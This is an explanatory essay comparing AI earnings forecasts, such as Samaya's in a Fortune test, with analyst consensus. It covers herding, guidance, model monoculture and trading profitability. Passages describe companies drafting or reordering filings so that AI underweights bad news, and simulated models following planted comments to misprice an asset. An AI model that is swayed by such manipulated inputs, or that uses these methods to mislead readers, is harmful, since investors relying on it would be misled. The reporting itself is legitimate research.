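The direction of the analysts' bias depends on the forecast horizon. A year ahead, their forecasts are usually too high, so a machine can beat them by lowering the number. Just before a report, the consensus is usually too low, so a machine usually has to raise it. The NBER result is therefore not evidence that a similar system would have beaten the analysts in October 2026. A system that had learned to lower analysts' forecasts might have adjusted most of the 50 forecasts in the wrong direction.

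Wang's models may have had this problem. On average, their direct forecasts were higher than only 43% of the analysts' forecasts. Of all the forecasts, 35% were below every analyst's and only 24% were above. If companies in that sample beat the consensus as often as S&P 500 companies now do, a model that leaned slightly high would have won more often without understanding the filings any better. (The beat rate for GAAP earnings across so many years may have been lower.)

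*Fortune*'s test compares forecasts as they stand shortly before an earnings report, when the quarter is over and rivals have often reported. Analysts have this information too, so it doesn't automatically favor the AI. But the AI can update every forecast the night before a report, while some of the analysts' forecasts will be out of date.

*You have a point* also uses machine learning to forecast earnings just before companies report, but it estimates the probability of every possible result instead of a single figure. For Harrow, that could mean a 20% chance of earning less than $1.00, a 60% chance of $1.00 to $1.08, and a 20% chance of more than $1.08. Samaya's single figures don't show whether its incorrect estimate for Yum Brands was less certain than its estimate for Permian Resources, which was exactly right.

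The difference in benchmarks makes the contrast between Samaya and Wang's models larger. Samaya usually beat the analysts' average, while Wang's models couldn't reliably beat a typical analyst. Something other than the benchmark must have made Samaya's task easier or its system better.

Part of the answer could be that Wang and colleagues used GAAP EPS, which includes one-off items that are almost impossible to foresee from a filing. A large one can decide which forecast is closer. At UPS, for example, one-off charges would have turned Samaya's win into a loss on a GAAP basis. Over thousands of filings, such items make it harder to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

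The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026. Wang's had between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the leading models are generally much larger. None had been trained on this task, while Samaya's system probably had some training on it.

General training in finance doesn't seem to be enough, though. Developers had adapted five of Wang's 13 models to finance. One of these five was the only model to beat the median analyst more than half the time, at 52.5%, and only with anchoring. In Shu's test, two of the four finance models were right no more than 12% of the time, often because they didn't answer in the required format or write sensible sentences. Shu and colleagues suspect that too much training on financial text had damaged these models' general language ability.

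A model's inputs may matter as much as its size. *Grounding Long Financial Text with Semantically-Enriched Tables via Multimodal Learning* (2026) tested programs on an earnings prediction task and found that financial tables were much more useful than text. Simply adding text to the tables made predictions worse. Text helped only when the program used the tables as its foundation and the text as a supplement. Shu's models had only the earnings call, and Wang's had managers' commentary plus ranks in place of a full set of accounts. Samaya's had filings and news reports, and possibly much else.

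Company size should have made *Fortune*'s test harder for Samaya, because all 50 companies were large. *Expectations Matter* found the machine's remaining advantage mainly among small companies, and the York network was most useful for small and medium-sized ones. Fewer analysts follow these companies, so a program has less expert work to compete with. Raghu's explanation for Samaya's losses, that the consensus is hardest to beat for the very biggest companies, is consistent with these studies. But it also makes Samaya's 40 wins more surprising. One obvious possible explanation is that the system had learned to favor estimates above the consensus.

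Memory is a smaller concern in this comparison because it could only have improved the backtested models' results. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) found that programs trained on later text had a small advantage in predicting earnings surprises, but Wang's and Shu's models did badly despite any such advantage. Language models seem to have rarely been tested on earnings published after their training data ended, so *Fortune*'s result is unusual, though small.

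### Combining analysts with machines

Ball and Ghysels (2018), one of the studies reviewed in *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that combining its statistical forecasts with analysts' forecasts was consistently more accurate than using the analysts' forecasts alone. The study's forecasts covered horizons of a quarter or less, which is closer to *Fortune*'s test than most of this research.

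A machine can improve the combination even if it is worse than the analysts. Let a be the analysts' typical error, m the machine's, and r the correlation between their errors. If neither is biased, the typical error of a simple average of the two forecasts is:

½ × √(a² + m² + 2ram)

Suppose the analysts are typically off by five cents and the machine by six. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of their forecasts is off by about 4.8 cents, which is better than either alone. If the correlation is 0.8, the average is off by about 5.2 cents, and the investor would be better off using the analysts' forecast alone. The average helps only if the machine's errors are different enough from the analysts', which is difficult to achieve if its forecast is based on the same guidance and starts from the consensus.

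Averaging the two forecasts wouldn't have improved on Samaya's overall accuracy for the five companies for which *Fortune* published complete figures. The average would have been off by 3.7%, compared with 2.5% for Samaya and 5.0% for the consensus. Samaya and the consensus were both too high on Verizon and both too low on UPS, Palantir and Yum Brands, and averaging two forecasts that miss in the same direction gives an error halfway between them. Samaya was exactly right on Permian Resources, so averaging would have made that forecast worse. The other 45 companies may include cases where one forecast was too high and the other too low, and averaging could have helped there.

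Averaging two finished forecasts is also a poor model of how an analyst works with an AI. The analyst might use the AI to find a detail in a filing, or notice that its forecast depends on a factory that has since closed. The analyst might also trust the AI too much, or ignore it when it is right. A good trial would randomly give some analysts access to the AI and compare their next forecasts with those of analysts without access.

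*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2022) studies cooperation, but with forecasts of share prices 12 months ahead. The researchers avoided earnings because managers have some control over the figure they report. That control is a problem for any comparison of an AI with the consensus. Suppose Harrow is on course to earn $0.99, but its managers find two cents of savings to beat the consensus of $1.00, and it reports $1.01. An AI that had correctly worked out $0.99 from the sales and costs would be two cents off, while the consensus would be one cent off.

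## Are AI forecasts free of the pressures that bend analysts' estimates?

### Peer pressure and phone calls

Roberts argues that Samaya got its 40 wins because an AI model, unlike an analyst, doesn't feel peer pressure, and executives can't sway it with friendly phone calls or gloomy briefings. If investors come to rely on such models, companies may soon have to beat earnings targets that their executives couldn't talk down.

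A language model has no career to protect and doesn't need access to management, so it lacks an analyst's reasons to withhold a higher estimate. But it can still produce a low estimate if the documents it reads point to one.

*Fortune*'s results only partly fit this explanation. If Samaya won by resisting companies' attempts to lower analysts' estimates, the companies it won on should have beaten the consensus. UPS, Palantir and Permian Resources did, but Verizon did not, so something else must have helped Samaya there.

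Samaya's chief executive, Raghu, told Roberts that training on analyst notes could teach the system the analysts' desire for consensus. The system could reproduce the effects of that desire without having any motive to conform. A model that had learned to continue analysts' notes well would forecast about $1.00 for Harrow Tools, because that is what an analyst would write.

Post-training on reported earnings should push the other way. If Harrow keeps reporting $1.05 when the notes say $1.00, the training will favor forecasts near $1.05, and the notes might even help by supplying facts about Harrow's business. Raghu's concern is therefore a prediction about one way of training the system, and there doesn't seem to be a public test of it. (Wang and colleagues' models moved closer to the analysts when they had to start from the consensus, but that was an effect of the instructions, not of training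 on notes.)

### Reading what management chose to say

Even without analyst notes, much of the material Samaya's system learns from is management's own account of the business. A model also receives the same public guidance as analysts. If Harrow's guidance is $0.97 to $1.01, a model that takes it literally will forecast about $0.99, which is lower than most analysts would forecast. A model that has learned that Harrow usually beats the top of its range by four cents will forecast $1.05. The most important factor is whether the model has learned not to take what managers publish at face value.

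Some models are easily swayed by tone. In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) gave six small models invented earnings announcements and asked whether the share price would react well or badly the next day. Khaybullina kept the reported EPS fixed and changed the stated consensus, turning the same result from a beat into a miss. A separate change switched the commentary between lines such as "I feel optimistic about this announcement" and "I feel pessimistic about this announcement". The models were told that these opinions contained no additional facts.

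The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the probability the model gave to a good reaction. The last column shows how often the model was right when asked directly whether the company had beaten the consensus, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Parameters | Pessimistic to optimistic tone | Miss to beat | Recognized a beat or miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5bn | +4.0 | −0.2 | 55% |
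| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1bn | +0.2 | −0.1 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5bn | +30.4 | −0.2 | 64% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7bn | +6.5 | −0.1 | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8bn | +45.0 | +6.6 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6bn | +9.8 | +86.8 | 96% |

Tone mattered more than the earnings result for five of the six models, but that count makes the problem look worse than it is. TinyLlama barely responded to either, and the four smallest models could hardly tell a beat from a miss, so they had little chance of using the result. Phi-3.5-mini is more worrying because it usually recognized a beat, yet optimistic wording moved its forecast almost seven times as much as the earnings result did.

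The largest model responded mainly to the earnings. The leading models of late 2026 are far larger and would probably do at least as well, though Khaybullina didn't test any of them. The task was also to predict a share price, and a forecaster might reasonably expect investors to react to tone. A forecaster has less reason to adjust an EPS estimate for tone that carries no facts.

Tone does carry some information in real earnings calls. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, studied 35,203 calls in which US companies presented their annual results. Matera trained one machine-learning model to predict the forecasts that analysts published in the 15 days after a call, and another to predict the earnings that companies later reported. A language model, instructed to keep the figures unchanged, then rewrote the executives' remarks, for example to sound more optimistic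 or to emphasize risk more. Matera fed the new versions into both models to estimate how much each change would move analysts' forecasts and how much it should move them, based on the change in predicted earnings.

By this measure, analysts react too strongly to optimism and too weakly to talk of risk. But no analyst saw the rewritten calls, so these results are a program's predictions of how analysts would react. The rewriting also sometimes changed more than the tone. In one of Matera's examples, it changed a quarter "in line with our expectations" to one "surpassing expectations", which should lead an analyst to raise a forecast.

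The wording also improved the predictions only slightly. Using hundreds of financial and market measures, the model explained about 68% of the variation in analysts' expected one-year earnings changes. Adding the wording raised that to about 69%. Matera studied forecasts one to three years ahead, where analysts tend to be too high, so the study doesn't show that gloomy wording lowers their forecasts for the next quarter.

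Matera's design clarifies Raghu's concern because the two models received the same kinds of data but were trained to predict different things. The model trained on analysts' forecasts learned to copy the analysts' reactions to optimism and risk. The model trained on reported earnings learned different weights, and its average squared error for the year ahead was 8% lower than the analysts', mostly because of the financial data rather than the wording. A system can therefore use management's account without adopting the analysts' response to it, if its developers train it on reported earnings.

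Language models may also help identify executives who aren't being forthcoming, according to researchers in Germany and the US who gave earnings call transcripts to GPT-4 Turbo (*Fortune*, 2024).

### How companies might respond

If investors judged companies against AI estimates, companies might still guide low, even if the AI corrected for low guidance so well that it no longer fooled anyone. Suppose a model has learned to add four cents to the top of Harrow's range. If Harrow starts publishing a range that tops out at the $1.05 it really expects, the model forecasts $1.09 and Harrow misses by four cents. The model would eventually learn that Harrow had changed, but until then candid guidance would keep leading to missed estimates.

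Harrow could also stop giving guidance. There is some evidence that companies have given less of it since investors began using AI. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared companies before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. They assumed that analysts with technical skills or a technical degree were more likely to use AI. After the launch, companies covered by at least one such analyst cut back on forecasts of their own results, relative to other companies, by 19.8% of the average rate.

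The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, and the gap began to open one quarter later. But the researchers couldn't observe who used ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that companies with technical analysts may have differed in other ways, such as how much AI affected their business.

In the study's model, companies with weak news stay silent rather than talk down a target, and AI makes silence more attractive because it sometimes invents a disclosure that never happened. A current system that can search for the original announcement is less likely to do this. The study counts company forecasts of all kinds, so it doesn't show that companies gave less *downward* guidance. If they withdrew useful guidance too, both analysts and AI would have less to work with.

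The evidence that companies change their wording for machines is stronger. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* that automated downloads of companies' annual and quarterly filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. Companies with many machine readers used fewer words that software scores as negative. To test whether the machines were the reason, Cao and colleagues examined how filings changed after a financial word list was published in 2011 and after BERT, an early language model, came out in 2018. Both showed companies more about how software would judge their wording, and those with more machine readers cut back further on language it would score as negative. Audio software also rated their executives' speech as more positive and excited.

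Avoiding a few words should work less well on modern language models, which take context into account, but companies have other methods to try. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some are drafting filings so that AI is more likely to miss or play down bad news. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students practice this in class. They can reorder a filing's paragraphs but not rewrite them, and the order can matter because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

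Advisers are also telling companies how to communicate when machines are listening. FGS Global's *How to Write When a Machine is Listening* tells executives to keep good and bad news in separate sentences, far apart. IR Impact's *Anatomy of the modern earnings call* (2026) warns that trading systems can react within seconds to words such as "deterioration". Romanek's *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters* recommends clean formatting and honest, unscripted-sounding calls, since investors use AI to look for evasiveness. The fact that companies are getting this advice doesn't show that any of it works.

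Most of it is meant to make a company sound better, which could backfire when the next forecast is due. If Harrow's cheerful October call leads AI models to forecast $1.12 for the following quarter instead of $1.08, Harrow has a harder target to meet. A company that wanted to manage AI estimates would have to sound confident about its long-term future and cautious about the next three months, just as it does with analysts.

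AI forecasts could even be easier to manage than analysts' estimates in one respect. Harrow could run 100 versions of its guidance through the models that investors use and publish the one that produces the lowest forecast, which it can't do with an analyst. Matera suggests that managers could test different wordings this way. Investors could defend themselves by keeping their models and instructions private, or by giving more weight to figures than to commentary.

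Companies are also using AI to write their disclosures. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive but didn't seem to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead used less of it. But Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of the sections where US companies list their risks, which found that investors seemed to learn less from the text when AI was more involved in drafting it.

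### Many models, one mistake

Analysts herd partly because they watch one another. AI models could produce similar forecasts without any contact, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an event would happen by a given date. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between people. By the formula used earlier for *Fortune*'s 50 companies, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

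The measure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro calculates an error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the predicted probability. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had made any particular mistake. The models were also old by late 2026, and the questions weren't about earnings.

Running one model many times adds even less variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on the same model carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. When the agents traded with one another, they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent working alone (70.2%).

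Switching to better models may not help. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models make trading decisions in 64 situations. After allowing for each model's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, they found that more capable models behaved more alike. Having the same developer made no clear difference.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset. When the models received accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the true value. But when every model read the same eight comments claiming that the value was 25% to 30% too high, the price ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so part of the error came from models following instructions. Real markets have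 many assets and other investors who could profit from correcting the price.

For earnings, the equivalent of those comments would be a gloomy briefing that every model reads. If ten AI forecasters all took Harrow's guidance literally, their average could be as low as the analysts' consensus, and their close agreement would make it look reliable. None of these studies tested models on earnings, so this is only a possibility. Analysts' errors are also correlated, and comparing them with the models' errors would require forecasts from several AI systems and from analysts for the same companies.

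Analysts' forecasts could also become more alike if analysts all consulted the same few AI models. Spiro looked for a similar effect on a public forecasting website after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear sign of one. But the test covered only 179 questions and had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

If AI estimates became widely known, analysts might stay close to them for the same safety they now find in the consensus. Or they might use the AI estimates to justify bolder forecasts. An analyst who wanted to forecast $1.06 for Harrow could tell the company's managers that a respected model's estimate was already $1.05. Both possibilities are guesses, and which one happens may depend on whether AI firms publish their estimates or sell them only to clients.

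## Can investors profit from a more accurate estimate?

Samaya's customers are mostly professional investors, who would pay for earnings forecasts that helped them make money. A forecast can be more accurate than the consensus and still not help them do that, because investors have to trade at the current share price, which may already reflect better information than the consensus does.

### When a correct forecast earns nothing

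Suppose the published consensus for Harrow Tools is $1.00, but investors have noticed strong drill sales and actually expect $1.04. An AI also forecasts $1.04, and Harrow reports exactly that. The AI's forecast was four cents more accurate than the consensus, but Harrow only earned what investors expected, so they have no reason to pay more for the shares. Someone who bought because of the AI's forecast earns nothing and still pays the trading costs.

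To make money, a trader needs the forecast to be on the correct side of what investors expect. Let F be the forecast, M the figure investors expect and A the reported figure. If the share price rises when A is above M and falls when A is below it, the trade pays when:

(F − M) × (A − M) > 0

The table shows some possible results when the consensus is $1.00 and investors expect $1.04. The trader buys if the AI's forecast is above $1.04 and sells short if it is below. (Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, in the hope of buying them back for less.)

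| AI forecast | Harrow reports | Forecast win? | Trade | Result before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.04 | $1.04 | Yes | None | Nothing |
| $1.03 | $1.05 | Yes | Sell short | Loss |
| $1.02 | $1.02 | Yes | Sell short | Profit |
| $1.12 | $1.05 | No | Buy | Profit |

The trade loses money in the second row, where the AI is much closer than the consensus, and makes money in the last row, where the AI is further off.

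Nobody publishes M, and a trader who uses the consensus in its place can lose money even with a perfect forecast. In the third row, the AI's forecast of $1.02 is above the consensus, so that trader would have bought the shares just before they fell.

### What investors really expect

Past returns suggest that investors don't take the consensus at face value. If they did, most companies would pleasantly surprise them, and buying every company's shares just before its report would be an easy way to make money. Using the five-year averages for beats (78% of companies, with a 1.0% rise) and assuming that the rest all missed (with a 3.0% fall), the average gain from buying every company was:

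0.78 × 1.0% − 0.22 × 3.0% ≈ 0.1%

Shares that return 10% a year gain about 0.2% in an average week, so this result is unremarkable even before trading costs. The penny rule could easily have matched Samaya's 40 wins, but it would have been useless for deciding which shares to trade because its estimates are above the consensus for every company.

Traders have long shared unofficial "whisper" numbers, which are meant to be closer to what investors expect. A whisper of $1.04 for Harrow would explain why its shares didn't move in the first example. Whispers are hard to use as evidence, though, because it is often unclear who produced them or when.

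Prediction markets offer a more public alternative. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if Harrow beats $1.00 trades at $0.79. If traders' uncertainty about the result follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five cents, that price implies an expectation of about $1.04. *Financial Prediction Markets* describes a method for converting contract prices into expected earnings. The resulting estimates were more accurate than analysts' forecasts, and they helped explain how share prices reacted to earnings even after accounting for those forecasts. This is good evidence that investors use more than the consensus, but the estimates aren't a perfect measure of M because they overreacted to news in the short term.

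Another approach is to improve the consensus itself. LSEG's StarMine SmartEstimate is a weighted average that gives more weight to recent forecasts and to analysts with good records. LSEG treats a gap of more than 2% between this estimate and the plain consensus as a significant sign of a coming earnings surprise. In the earlier example, one stale forecast pulled Harrow's consensus down to $0.98. A weighted estimate of $1.00 would be just over 2% higher.

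According to *S&P 500 Earnings Insight* (Dhillon, 2026), gaps between SmartEstimate and the consensus can last for weeks, but the consensus often moves towards SmartEstimate as more analysts update their forecasts, which can affect the share price before the earnings report. A trader may therefore have to buy well before earnings day. LSEG sells SmartEstimate, so its description is weaker evidence than an independent test of trading profits would be.

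*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) tests more directly whether predictable surprises move prices. Shimao built a simple model and a richer one to predict US companies' earnings surprises from public data. The richer model used longer histories and could find more complex patterns. Say the simple model predicts that Harrow will beat the consensus by one cent, the richer model predicts three cents, and Harrow beats it by five. The richer model has added two cents to the predicted surprise, and two cents remain unpredicted.

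Across 55,740 earnings announcements, stock prices reacted only about 28% as much to each extra cent of surprise that the richer model predicted as to each cent it failed to predict. The smaller reaction was hard to distinguish from zero.

One explanation is that investors had already worked out what the richer model had. But Shimao found no sign that prices gradually moved in the predicted direction between the forecast and the report, which were typically about 24 trading days apart. If the price reflected the information, it probably did so before the model made its forecast.

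The other explanation is that investors care less about this kind of surprise. Some companies beat the consensus repeatedly, a pattern that a model can learn easily but that may be a poor guide to their future profits. When Shimao compared each company with its own average, the predicted surprises faded quickly and had begun to reverse by the fourth later report. Either explanation would make it harder to profit on earnings day from a better reading of public documents, which is how Samaya says it makes its forecasts.

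### How much the earnings surprise explains

The earnings surprise explains only about 5% of the variation in same-day share-price moves, according to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*. Adding everything else researchers had learned over decades raised the figure to about 8%.

Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, got considerably further. They gave three leading AI models the transcripts of companies' earnings calls and asked them to estimate how the shares had reacted. The sample was 1,849 US earnings announcements made during the fourth quarter of 2025, according to LeCompte (2026), in *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs*. The best models explained about 17% of the variation. (Koijen's own figure is 20%.)

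These models used information released with the results to explain a simultaneous price move, so they didn't forecast earnings and nobody could have used them to buy shares the day before. Koijen and Levy ran the test live to avoid lookahead bias.

The models improved partly by writing down what they learned in digital notebooks that people can read. One lesson was that good news is often already in the price. Record profits or 20% growth weren't enough to move a stock when investors already expected them. The models also took account of guidance and how executives talked about the results.

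Other research also suggests that the words matter more than the EPS. According to *Measuring What is Repeated and Novel in Earnings Disclosures Using Optimal Transport* (2026), press releases and earnings calls were each better than the earnings surprise at predicting how shares performed on the day. Shares did best when a large positive surprise came with favorable news on the call that wasn't in the press release. Those in the top fifth on both measures gained 5.5% on average, and those in the bottom fifth on both lost 5.6%.

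A trader can lose money even with an accurate forecast. Samaya correctly predicted that Verizon's revenue would fall short of the consensus, but the shares rose 1.4% right after the announcement. Someone who had sold them short because of the forecast would have started with a loss.

Still, 5% can be worth a lot of money to a professional trader who makes hundreds of trades. Suppose a company's shares typically move by 6% on earnings day, in either direction, and a trader knows every EPS surprise in advance. The trader buys when the surprise is better than usual and sells short when it is worse. If surprises and price moves both follow bell curves, the trader will be right about the direction only 57% of the time, but will earn an average of about 1.1% per trade before costs.

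Samaya's forecasts would earn less than that, because they are sometimes wrong and because investors already know some of what they contain.

### A market where the forecasts did pay

AI forecasts have made money in at least one market linked to earnings, though not by predicting EPS. Kalshi, a prediction market, sells contracts that pay $1 if a company's executives say a particular word on their next earnings call. *NoLBERT Calls It* (Vatsal, 2026) tested a language model that combined the text of each company's two previous calls with a record of how often executives had used the word before. The test covered 70,231 contracts on calls held in 2025 and 2026. The model couldn't have memorized those calls, because its general training text ended in 1995 and its further training on earnings calls stopped at 2023.

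A week before a call, the model's forecast contained information that the Kalshi price lacked. Combining the two gave an average squared error 2.3% lower than that of the price alone. The price then moved about a third of the way towards the forecast, and by the hour of the call the price no longer lacked that information.

Suppose a contract on the word "tariff" costs $0.40 a week before the call, and the model gives a 70% chance that an executive will say it. By the call, the price has risen to about $0.50. In Vatsal's results, outcomes justified a partial move like this but not a larger one, so executives in such cases would say the word about half the time. The model's 70% would be too high, but a trader who bought at $0.40 would still make ten cents on average before fees.

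Trading on disagreements between the model and the market price earned 5.4 cents per contract after fees. The same trading rule earned 0.3 cents when it used the price alone, so nearly all of the profit came from the model. At 5.4 cents per contract, a trader who bought 200 contracts would make about $11, and buying many more might push the price up.

A model would probably find less mispricing in the shares of large companies than in this market, because far more professionals compete to price Amazon's shares than to price the chance that someone at Amazon says "tariff". Timing could matter in both markets. *Fortune* required Samaya's forecasts only a day before each report, and a forecast that would have been valuable a week earlier may be worth little by then.

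### How to test whether Samaya's forecasts make money

Roberts scored each forecast by how close it was to the reported figure, which measures accuracy, not returns. Share prices are public, so anyone with the spreadsheet could calculate what a trader would have earned on the 50 companies, but that calculation alone would not be a convincing test.

Each forecast needs a reliable time stamp, because the test has to use a price that was available after the forecast and before the results. Suppose Samaya sends its forecast for Harrow at noon on Tuesday, and Harrow reports that evening. A trader can buy on Tuesday afternoon. If the shares open 5% higher on Wednesday, a trader who waits until then to buy misses that gain.

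The trading rule also has to be fixed before the season starts. Otherwise, someone could try 50 rules afterwards and publish the one that happened to work. For example, the rule could be to buy a stock when Samaya's forecast is more than 2% above SmartEstimate, sell it short when the forecast is more than 2% below, and close every trade at the end of the next trading day. The test should also run the same rule with a simpler forecast, such as the consensus plus each company's usual earnings surprise, because investors wouldn't need the AI if the simpler forecast earned just as much.

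Returns should be measured against the market or the company's industry, since almost any selection of shares makes money when the whole market is rising. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) describes a trading test in which an AI ranked large US companies every day from April 2025 to January 2026. The 20 it ranked highest returned about 50%, compared with 26% for the index they came from. After adjustment for several known sources of return, the advantage was 0.184% a day.

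Trading costs can use up an advantage of that size. If a trader can buy Harrow's shares at $60.03 but sell them at only $59.97, buying and selling costs 0.1% even when the price doesn't change. An extra cost of 0.1% a day would remove more than half of the AI's daily gain. Short sellers also pay to borrow the shares, and a large fund's own orders can move the price before it has finished buying.

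The test would also have to run for several quarters. If returns typically vary by 6% per trade, the average over 50 independent trades has a standard error of about 0.85 percentage points, so an average profit would have to be about 1.7% to stand out clearly from luck. Even the trader who knew every EPS surprise in advance would earn only about 1.1% per trade, so a test the size of *Fortune*'s probably couldn't show that perfect EPS forecasts were profitable.

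If Samaya's forecasts earned 0.5% per trade, it would take nearly 600 independent trades to reach the same standard. At 50 companies a quarter, that would take about three years. Forecasting every company in the S&P 500 would be much faster, but one season still wouldn't be enough because companies that report in the same season are not fully independent.

A backtest could provide thousands of trades immediately, but the AI might remember the results from its training. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested AI trading agents around earnings and bad news, and its title states its conclusion. Vatsal also found that backtesting on years covered by a model's training text exaggerated its performance. The exaggeration was 5.5 times as large for a model with modern general training as for the one whose general training ended in 1995.

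Good results might not last, either. Koijen and Levy point out that prices adjust as investors adopt AI, which can erode the patterns that made it profitable. In one of Shimao's simulated markets, investors could pay to upgrade to a larger forecasting model. Once a group making up 55% of the market had all upgraded, the benefit of upgrading fell by 44%, because the price already reflected much of what the larger model could work out. If Samaya sold the same forecasts to every large hedge fund, its clients would compete to make the same trades.
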